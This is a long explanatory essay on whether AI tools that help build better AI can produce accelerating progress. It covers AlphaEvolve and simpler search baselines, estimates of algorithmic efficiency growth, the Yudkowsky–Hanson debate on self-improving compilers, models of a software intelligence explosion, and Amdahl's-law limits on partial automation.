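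AlphaEvolve has the same three parts as older AutoML. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a form of encryption, describes how it works. A programmer supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
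2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles each new program and runs the evaluator on it.
4. It adds the best programs to the database if they also give correct results.

The system also preserves variety, for example by evolving several separate populations. If it kept only the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill up with near-copies of one program.

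According to Google Cloud, which sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, the system found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also made one kernel, a small program that runs a single operation on the chip, 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even a large improvement to it could not change the total much.

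A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but is small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a common estimate, it grows by 1% in a little over three days.

Other gains are larger or harder to judge. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, says that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The system has also become a regular tool for designing TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and one circuit it proposed went directly into the next generation. This is a feedback loop from AI to AI hardware, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much the chips improved.

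Google DeepMind also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had presumably tuned Gemini's training much more thoroughly, which left less for AlphaEvolve to improve. All these figures come from the company that makes and sells the tool, and it has an obvious reason to choose its best examples.

### Testing code evolution against simpler methods

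*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) repeated the test of random choice on systems of this kind. It compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems. One simple method asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. All three methods had a budget of $20 per problem.

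Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling with earlier examples did so on six. The table shows three of the nine. In circle packing, 26 circles must fit into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The kissing number is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central one of the same size, here in 11 dimensions. The third problem is to find the lowest possible value of a bound in mathematical analysis.

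| | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling with earlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve's results come from its own developers, who probably spent much more and gave the system more expert knowledge. The comparison can't show whether its large lead on the kissing number comes from those advantages or from a better search.

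Reformulating the problem helped far more than changing the search. AlphaEvolve and all the other methods had lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped: ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with it, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

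*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from guided search. In its tests, choosing promising programs as starting points beat both random search and always building on the current best program. Much of this testing used circle packing, where ShinkaEvolve also came out slightly ahead in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, so the two papers are compatible. Guided search can help on some problems, but it usually matters less than how a person has set the problem up.

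Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for AI agent designs, which looked for the best way to combine several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. Scores varied so much from run to run that the searches often selected designs that had just been lucky. All of them did worse than simply asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. More computing power for the search would not fix this unless some of it were used to make the scoring more reliable, and someone would again have to decide to do that.

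In the systems that Gideoni and colleagues examined, people usually still reformulated the problems and designed the evaluators, though a language model could in principle do these tasks too.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

If these tools made researchers much more productive, algorithmic efficiency might have started to grow faster once they came into use. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the growth in efficiency from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. It covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

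They started from a known formula for the loss of a language model:

*loss = A / N^α + B / D^β*

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. Bigger models and more text both lower the loss. To account for better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A 2020 model then behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D.

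In Ho and colleagues' best fit, the computing power needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. They extrapolate this to a gain of around 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but caution that they did not directly observe a gain that large. They also find that growth in computing power improved models more than algorithms did.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this factor piece by piece. They trained small networks with and without the main innovations of the period and compared the computing power each needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test brought the total for small models to about 76-fold.

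Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more computing power to reach. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a combined efficiency gain of 3,360 times for all the innovations.

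The transformer and a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more text together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than a smooth trend implies. However, their largest network had only 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate to much larger ones.

The table combines these two estimates with several newer ones that Cunningham and colleagues collected. They cite Whitfill and colleagues (2025) for the factor of 3.5 and Anson Ho (2026) for the factor of 10. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

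| What the estimate covers | Published | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, from 231 published models, 2012–2023 | 2024 | 2.8 times |
| Pre-training at growing scale, from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2025 | 2.1 times |
| Pre-training at small scale, from the same experiments | 2025 | 1.5 times |
| All stages of development | 2025 | 3.5 times |
| Training time to reach GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2026 | 2.5 times |
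| All stages of development | 2026 | 10 times |

The last row is weak evidence of a sudden acceleration, because it covers more than the pre-training estimates do and differs by a factor of almost three from another recent estimate with the same scope. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power behind models released since 2024 is uncertain, which makes any recent estimate less reliable. The figure for GPT-2's loss comes from a 700-fold fall over seven years. That is about the same pace as before, but we can't tell from a total for the whole period whether the last year or two were faster.

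Measured efficiency growth also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer because it is always twice as high.

### Whether the curve bends when a tool arrives

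Ho and colleagues tested for a one-time change in the pace of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after each date, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. TensorFlow came out just before the start of 2016, when the test shows no marked change. PyTorch and the first neural architecture searches appeared close to the start of 2017.

So does the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it made training about seven times as efficient, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77-fold for that year's computing budgets. These estimates are far apart, but no framework or architecture search has a measured effect on language models close to either one. People designed the transformer without an automated search. The data from before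 2017 are sparse, so the bend itself is uncertain.

The transformer's inventors used TensorFlow to build and train it. Without a framework, they might have found the same design, perhaps a year later, or they might have given up after a few failed attempts. We can't tell which from an efficiency curve, because it shows only what happened with the framework available.

The smooth curve is also weak evidence because its smoothness is partly built into the method. Ho and colleagues fitted a constant rate of improvement, and they say their model is poorly suited to finding short speedups or slowdowns. If a framework had made researchers 30% faster and all of this had turned into faster progress, the halving time would have dropped from eight months to about six, which is well inside their range of 5 to 14 months. If researchers had switched to the framework gradually over several years, the change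 would have been even harder to see.

Some of the benefits would not show up in the measure used by Ho and colleagues, who calculate computing power from the size of the model and the amount of text. A framework that did the same arithmetic in half the time would leave their measure unchanged, as would the kernel that AlphaEvolve made 23% faster.

The computing power used for notable models was also growing about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this steady growth may explain much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers concentrated on methods that work well at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. If the supply had been fixed, they might have found different methods. In either case, a better tool could have offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and the curve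 of algorithmic progress would have looked just as smooth.

The pace of progress in a field shows little about how much its tools helped. An older example is linear programming, a mathematical method for problems such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. According to studies that Ho and colleagues review, better algorithms made one leading program for it more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Its speed doubled about every eight months, the same pace as for language models, long before Theano existed. From about 2001 to 2020, algorithms in the same field became only nine times faster, doubling in speed every six years. Programmers had much better tools in the later period, but presumably also harder problems left to solve, and the slowdown doesn't show how much slower they would have been with the tools of 1988.

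## Why do tools that help build better tools usually stop short of runaway progress?

A better tool usually speeds up only part of the work of building its successor, and the successor is usually harder to build. This feedback can therefore continue for decades without progress accelerating. Yudkowsky analysed the simple case of a compiler that optimises itself in 2008, and economists have since stated a general condition for acceleration, which earlier tools did not meet. If AI did all of the research, the outcome would depend mainly on how quickly improvements to software get harder to find. Some of the best estimates of that rate imply that progress would accelerate, and others imply that it would not.

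### A compiler that optimises itself

Developers can run an optimising compiler on its own code, and it seems that each faster compiler could then produce an even faster one, indefinitely.

Yudkowsky explained during his debate with Hanson why an optimising compiler can't keep speeding itself up by recompiling its own code. The first pass produces a faster compiler. But optimisation must not change a program's results, so the new compiler applies the same optimisations as the original, only sooner. When it compiles its own code again, it produces the same program as before.

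He then considered an exception. A compiler might reach a time limit before it has tried every possible optimisation. A faster version would try more of them in that time, so a second pass would improve on the first. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster. It can now do 1.2 times as much optimising within the limit, so the second pass gives a gain of 1.2 × 20% = 24% over the original. The third gives 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%, and with further passes the gain levels off at 25%.

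To find the limit for any compiler of this type, let k be the gain from the first pass (here 0.2) and g the total gain so far. Each pass follows the same rule:

*new total gain = k × (1 + g)*

Improvement ends when another pass leaves g unchanged, which means that g = k × (1 + g). Solving for g gives

*g = k / (1 − k)*

For k = 0.2 this is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. The table shows how much depends on k.

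| k | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 24.8% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 171% | 244% | 586% | 900% |
| 1 | 100% | 200% | 300% | 1,000% | none |
| 1.2 | 120% | 264% | 437% | 3,115% | none |

At k = 1, every pass adds as much as the first, so the total grows without limit and the formula divides by zero. Above 1, each pass adds more than the last. Yudkowsky called this arithmetic unrealistic because it assumes that more searching brings a proportional gain. A real compiler would presumably find the best optimisations early, so k would shrink with each pass and the gains would end sooner.

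Even a k above 1 would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In the bottom row, the compiler's speed ends up growing by about 20% per pass, so it doubles at regular intervals, as the neutron level did in Fermi's chain reaction. For growth to accelerate, each doubling would have to take less time than the last, for example because each pass also got shorter, and the self-optimising compiler doesn't even reach steady doubling.

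### EURISKO and Engelbart's mouse

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could change the way it looked for improvements, which an ordinary compiler can't do. It worked with rules of thumb, and it had further rules for suggesting and changing rules, which it could also apply to themselves. For example, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases that were close to extreme. Lenat used it to design computer circuits and to plan fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without ever having played a human. By his account, most of the intellectual effort went into finding a way to write rules that could change themselves without constantly breaking.

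EURISKO eventually stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat's help. He weeded out bad rules, but its discoveries didn't lead to enough new ones. Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO made changes either blindly or by simple fixed procedures, with no understanding of its own rules to guide it toward promising changes. Lenat had a different explanation, which led him to start Cyc, a huge collection of general knowledge that people enter by hand. Access to its own rules, and to the rules for changing them, was not enough to keep EURISKO improving. But it was one program on the computers of the early 1980s, so it can't show that every such program would stall.

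The other case in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted a team to build tools that would help it build better tools, and Hanson asked why this had not let him take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that k was below 1. A computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some in computing, but people still had to do most of the work of improving computers. Engelbart also couldn't keep the benefits to himself, because others could copy his ideas.

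Hanson thought a 10% gain was absurdly low for an office worker with modern computer tools compared with one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only gains that people can use to make better tools. An accounts department that works ten times as fast with spreadsheets adds nothing to k if it never builds tools. This distinction explains how a technology can transform an economy and still have weak feedback. Yudkowsky also doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind without Engelbart's mouse. Neither he nor Hanson had any measurements.

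### Giving engineers the computers of ten years later

Yudkowsky used an example about money to introduce a test for the strength of a feedback loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his savings would grow by 4% a year, compounding. One way to test how strong his feedback loop is would be to give him an extra $10,000 and see how much his future income rises.

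The equivalent test for tools is to give engineers the tools of ten years later, but no other knowledge from the future, and see how much faster they work. Yudkowsky's example was the chip maker Intel, at a time when computing power doubled about every 18 months. He imagined Intel's engineers using only computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would be about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. The engineers needed computers, but he didn't think computing power was what limited the speed of their research.

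He compared this with a world in which the engineers are themselves software and run on the chips they design. Doubling the chips' speed then doubles the speed at which the engineers think. If each doubling takes 18 months of their thinking, the first takes 18 calendar months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Chips from six doublings ahead would make research 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky didn't consider this scenario realistic. Among other things, it requires the engineers' instruments and robots to speed up along with their thoughts, and physical limits would eventually end the series. But it shows how much stronger the feedback becomes when improving a tool also speeds up the thinking of those who improve it.

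His guess about Intel soon drew an objection from a commenter called Jed, who said he had worked there for some years. Jed wrote that faster computers led to faster progress and that the effect was not small. Engineers found the slowest paths on a chip by simulating its physics, and the quality of the simulation usually depended on how much computing power they had. They could not simply use more of the old processors, because software that runs well on many processors at once was hard to write. Jed estimated that computers from ten years later would make a cycle of chip design run hundreds of times faster.

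Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on such simulations. However, Jed's estimate covered only design. The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes many physical experiments that computers can't speed up. Jed cautiously assumed that faster computers would not speed up process development at all. If so, the engineers could have produced far more designs, or bolder ones, while the number of transistors per chip, the measure used in Moore's law, grew at nearly the same pace. A tool can therefore do very well in Yudkowsky's test on one task but badly on the whole job. All this comes from one commenter's recollections, though they are more detailed than anything else in the exchange.

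Another participant, Tim Tyler, thought the test was too narrow. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel. But the same chips helped people all over the world write software and design other equipment, which Intel's engineers then used. Giving better computers to Intel alone leaves out most of this loop. In Tyler's view, a self-improving cycle of this kind is why technology advances steadily at all. A fairer test would give everyone the computers of ten years later, but the outcome is much harder to guess.

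Hanson accepted that such loops exist but argued that each factor can help the next one grow without overall growth speeding up. He noted that many innovations have opened up new ways to innovate, yet changes in the growth rate have been very rare. He also found Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard models of growth include. Yudkowsky replied that most self-improving AI systems would not take off either, and that a loop with weak or limited returns can stall for a very long time. Both agreed that a loop is not enough by itself to produce runaway progress, but neither had the numbers to settle how strong a loop involving AI would be.

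### Improvement by a whole civilisation

In the *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", Chiang takes a view close to Tyler's. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog essay written in reply, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole", not in individuals. The blogger mostly agrees on this point.

Compilers are a good example. The people who improved them drew on new hardware, new mathematics and each other's published work, none of which a compiler produces by compiling its own code. If all self-improvement depends on such varied contributions, a single AI system working on itself might stop improving, as EURISKO did.

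*on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers a similar argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives the best reply. It grants that the individuals who changed history typically needed more than intelligence. But it argues that our species as a whole has made a great deal of progress, so a simulated population of even average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. So even if self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, software might still do it, because enough copies of an AI system might work as a civilisation of their own. They would still depend on the outside world for chips and physical experiments, and a million copies of one system might have fewer different ideas than a million people.

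The same essay states that science has been accelerating because scientists use earlier results to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. That may be true, but the number of scientists has also grown enormously, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that this feedback loop is strong.

### The condition for acceleration, term by term

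In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, progress accelerates by itself only if the feedback strength exceeds 1. The feedback strength is the direct effect of past discoveries plus the product of two other elasticities.

The direct effect describes how past progress changes the difficulty of further progress. Earlier discoveries can help with later ones, but researchers also tend to make the easy ones first. If the direct effect is 0, these two influences cancel out, and the team adds the same absolute amount every year. Percentage growth still slows, because that amount is a shrinking share of what the team already has. If the direct effect is negative, the absolute amount also falls. If it is 1, growth continues at a constant percentage without any help from AI.

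The second quantity is how much faster research goes when AI becomes 1% more capable. It is low if AI helps with only a few tasks, or if researchers are mostly waiting for something else. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms get 1% more efficient.

The effect of efficiency on capability is multiplied by the effect of capability on research speed, because an improvement has to pass through both links before it returns to research. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.1%, the loop contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If either link is zero, the loop contributes nothing. An ordinary self-optimising compiler has one link at zero because its extra speed doesn't help it find new optimisations. Engelbart's mouse had a small link, if Yudkowsky was right about how little it helped people design the next computer.

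Other loops add to the total. A later version of the model includes Tyler's loop through the rest of the world, in which better AI raises a company's revenue or the output of the whole economy, and the money pays for more chips and data. The chips are then no longer an outside input, because AI generated the money for them. This loop could help progress accelerate even if the research loop were too weak by itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. Their model is also consistent with Hanson's view, since any number of loops can operate at once without bringing the total above 1.

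The total also depends on how much room for improvement is left. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, even a perfect optimiser can only double its speed. Other algorithms have become thousands of times more efficient and may have much further to go. So tools that had little left to improve, such as FORTRAN's successors, are a poor guide to tools that have a lot left to improve.

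### How steady progress can hide better tools

For most technologies, the direct effect is too small to sustain growth. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) as an elasticity "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms also find a value below 1 when no other feedback loops are included.

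This helps to explain premise 3 of the argument from earlier tools, that progress did not run away. Programmers' tools improved, but so did the difficulty of what they were trying to do, and companies made up the rest by hiring more people. An invented example shows how much better tools can leave the pace of progress unchanged:

| | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed for the next doubling | 1 | 16 |
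| Number of researchers | 1 | 4 |
| Output of each researcher because of better tools | 1 | 4 |
| Time for the next doubling | 2 years | 2 years |

The new tools made everyone four times as productive, and without them the next doubling would take eight years. An outsider who sees only the last row might miss this and conclude that the tools made no difference. Someone who also counts the researchers will find that the same progress takes four times as many people, and may conclude that each of them has become less productive.

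Jed described something similar at Intel. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the engineers' faster computers had done much of the extra work. He thought that with less computing power, Intel would have released new designs much more slowly.

The hidden gain is still not evidence of runaway progress. In the example, the tools offset only half of the growth in difficulty, measured in doublings, and the larger staff offset the other half. If the company had kept the same number of researchers, the next doubling would also have taken eight years, even with the better tools. Feedback from tools has not been enough for runaway progress mainly because the tools increased what each person could do but could not supply more people.

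### When AI replaces the researchers

That would change if AI could perform every task in AI research and development. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software could then improve itself at an accelerating pace on a fixed number of chips. More efficient software would let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so each improvement would also increase the number of AI researchers.

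A simple model measures progress in research papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two systems. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many more papers each further doubling needs. If each needs three times as many as the last, the second doubling needs six papers and takes two systems three months, and the third needs 18 and takes four systems four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of systems keeps doubling. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the second needs three papers and takes one and a half months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes eight months.

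Eth and Davidson define r, the returns to software research, as the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research work doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When r is exactly 1, each doubling of software needs twice as much research work as the previous one.

This is a special case of the condition from Cunningham and colleagues. If software grows as the total amount of work raised to the power r, then

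*rate of improvement = r × software^(1 − 1/r) × current research effort*

The exponent on software, 1 − 1/r, is the direct effect of past discoveries. When people do the research with the help of tools, better software increases the research effort only a little. The table assumes that 1% better software adds 0.2%. When AI systems do all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubles their number, 1% better software adds 1%.

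| r | Direct effect | Total with people and tools | Total with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

When people do the research with tools, every total in the table is below 1, and r would have to be above 5 for any of them to reach 1. With AI researchers, the totals in the last two rows rise above 1, even though software is no easier to improve. The record of earlier tools is therefore consistent with acceleration after full automation, because people were still doing most of the research in all those cases.

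It is much less clear whether r is above 1. The estimate that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant, from a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems, with linear programming at 1.1. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards, because improvements made after the main stage of training multiply the gains from better training, and because measures of efficiency don't capture new capabilities. They think each of these might double r, and their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

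These estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed supply of chips. They judged the size of each adjustment rather than measuring it, and the final range includes both steep acceleration and a rapid slowdown.

Better tools for human researchers could also distort the estimates. The study of image recognition measured effort by the number of researchers. If better libraries and faster computers were also making those researchers more productive each year, true effort grew faster than their number, and r is lower than estimated. If tools supplied a quarter of the growth in effort, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 1.05, barely above the threshold. A fall in the average quality of researchers would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

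A fixed supply of computing power could limit progress because researchers need it for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment by designing it better and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones to some extent. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Then even a huge improvement in algorithms would bring limited progress until someone built more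 chips.

Training could also slow the loop, since a leading model takes months to train. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. This assumes that efficiency keeps improving fast enough to both shorten training and increase effective computing power.

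Full automation could bring a burst of fast progress even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson expect that AI systems would soon do far more research than people do now, because the chips used to train a leading model can then run a very large number of copies of it. They guess that software's doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time starts at 30 days and r is 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in about 300 days, even though progress was slowing throughout. With r at 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An observer who saw only the first month could not tell the two cases apart.

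## Why does automating one part of the work raise total output so little?

When a tool speeds up one part of the work, the parts people still do take as long as before and soon account for nearly all the remaining time. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a tool that writes code instantly only doubles the researcher's output. Economists get similar results for whole economies. By one calculation, unlimited software would add only about 2% to output. By the same arithmetic, output would rise far more once machines do nearly everything, so much of the dispute is about how fast they will take over the last tasks. In AI research, the bottleneck may be computing power for experiments, but the evidence is contradictory.

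### Brooks's nine tenths

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, though he thought many smaller improvements together might. He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. The essence is working out in full detail what a program should do, including which data it needs and which steps it carries out. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing that design in a programming language and fitting it to the machine.

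In his view, the big gains of the past had come from removing accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, because programmers no longer had to think about registers and bits. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, spared programmers long waits for results, during which they forgot what they had been doing. But once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, nobody notices further improvement. Each tool stopped bringing gains once it had removed the difficulty it addressed.

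Brooks then asked how much of the work was still accidental. Unless that share was more than nine tenths, removing all of it could not give a tenfold gain. He believed it was much lower, since thinking already took up most of a programmer's time. He expected little help from the AI of his time for the same reason: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the same idea to research. He writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

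Brooks's conclusion depends on the size of the accidental share, which he estimated from experience rather than from measurements of how programmers divided their time.

### The formula for a single task

Suppose coding takes a share s of the time for a project, and a new tool makes coding k times as fast. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so

*new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)*

*speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)*

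As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.9, this limit is 1/0.1, or Brooks's factor of ten. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits.

The table applies it to researchers who spend a quarter, half or nine tenths of their time coding. These shares are only illustrations.

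| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times as fast | 5 times | 10 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |

In the middle row, a tool that makes coding five times as fast raises output by 67%. All later improvements in coding tools together can add at most another 20%, because coding now takes only a sixth of the researcher's time.

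The formula assumes that faster coding has no effect on the rest of the work, which even Brooks would have doubted. He recommended building quick prototypes because customers can't say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it. On that view, faster coding also makes it easier to decide what to build. A researcher who can program an idea in ten minutes may test it instead of debating it for an afternoon. But faster coding can also add to the rest of the work, because someone has to check the extra code. This may partly explain why large increases in code written lead to smaller increases in products released.

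Brooks also described how sharing software gets around the limit without anyone programming faster. If n customers use the same program, its developers are in effect n times as productive, and each customer avoids both the essential and the accidental work. Shared libraries brought this kind of gain to machine learning.

### When one input can replace another

The formula assumes that every unit of output needs fixed amounts of each kind of work. Real work is usually more flexible. For example, a team with unlimited code but little time to think might try many crude ideas instead of a few good ones.

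Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises 1% relative to another, users shift the ratio of the two inputs by about σ% towards the one that became relatively cheaper. In a fixed recipe, σ is 0. When σ is below 1, output stays finite however much there is of one input, because the others remain essential. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input is enough for unlimited output.

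Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the limit on research output when AI does a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantity. If all tasks start out equal, the limit relative to the starting point is the product of two factors:

*limit = 1/(1 − s) × [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))*

The factor 1/(1 − s) comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If half the tasks no longer need anyone, twice as many people can work on the other half. The other factor comes from substitution, because plentiful results from the automated tasks partly make up for scarce results from the rest. The table shows the limit with and without the movement of people.

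| σ | Do people move to the remaining tasks? | 25% of tasks automated | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Yes | 1.33 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | No | 1.13 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1.5 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | No | 1.33 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1.8 | 4 | 100 |

The formula 1/(1 − s) therefore holds if the recipe is fixed and people move to the remaining work, which is Brooks's case, or if σ is one half and nobody moves. If the recipe is fixed and programmers can only program, instant code would not raise total output.

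With 90% of tasks automated, the limit on the gain in output ranges from none to a hundredfold, depending on σ. Anyone who applies 1/(1 − s) to a real organisation implicitly assumes a particular value of σ.

### Jones and Tonetti's measurements

In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much past automation contributed to US growth. They use official statistics for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for several industries over shorter periods. Their measure is total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given combination of labour and capital. They set σ to 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour.

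The statistics don't show what share of tasks machines did in each year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks, such as engine assembly for carmakers, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

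Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the historical rate but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. In their account, making a machine better at a task it already does raises total output less and less, because other tasks limit it. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

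The estimate falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. It depends even more on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. This gap would shrink to 0.1 points if automation had proceeded at only half the rate that ChatGPT reported. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how consistent the answers are.

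They calculate what would happen if machines could do everything that software does today in unlimited quantity. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. With everything else unchanged, total output would rise by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They repeat the calculation for half of all paid labour, a rough stand-in for everything a person can do on a computer. That labour makes up a third of the economy, yet an unlimited amount of it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

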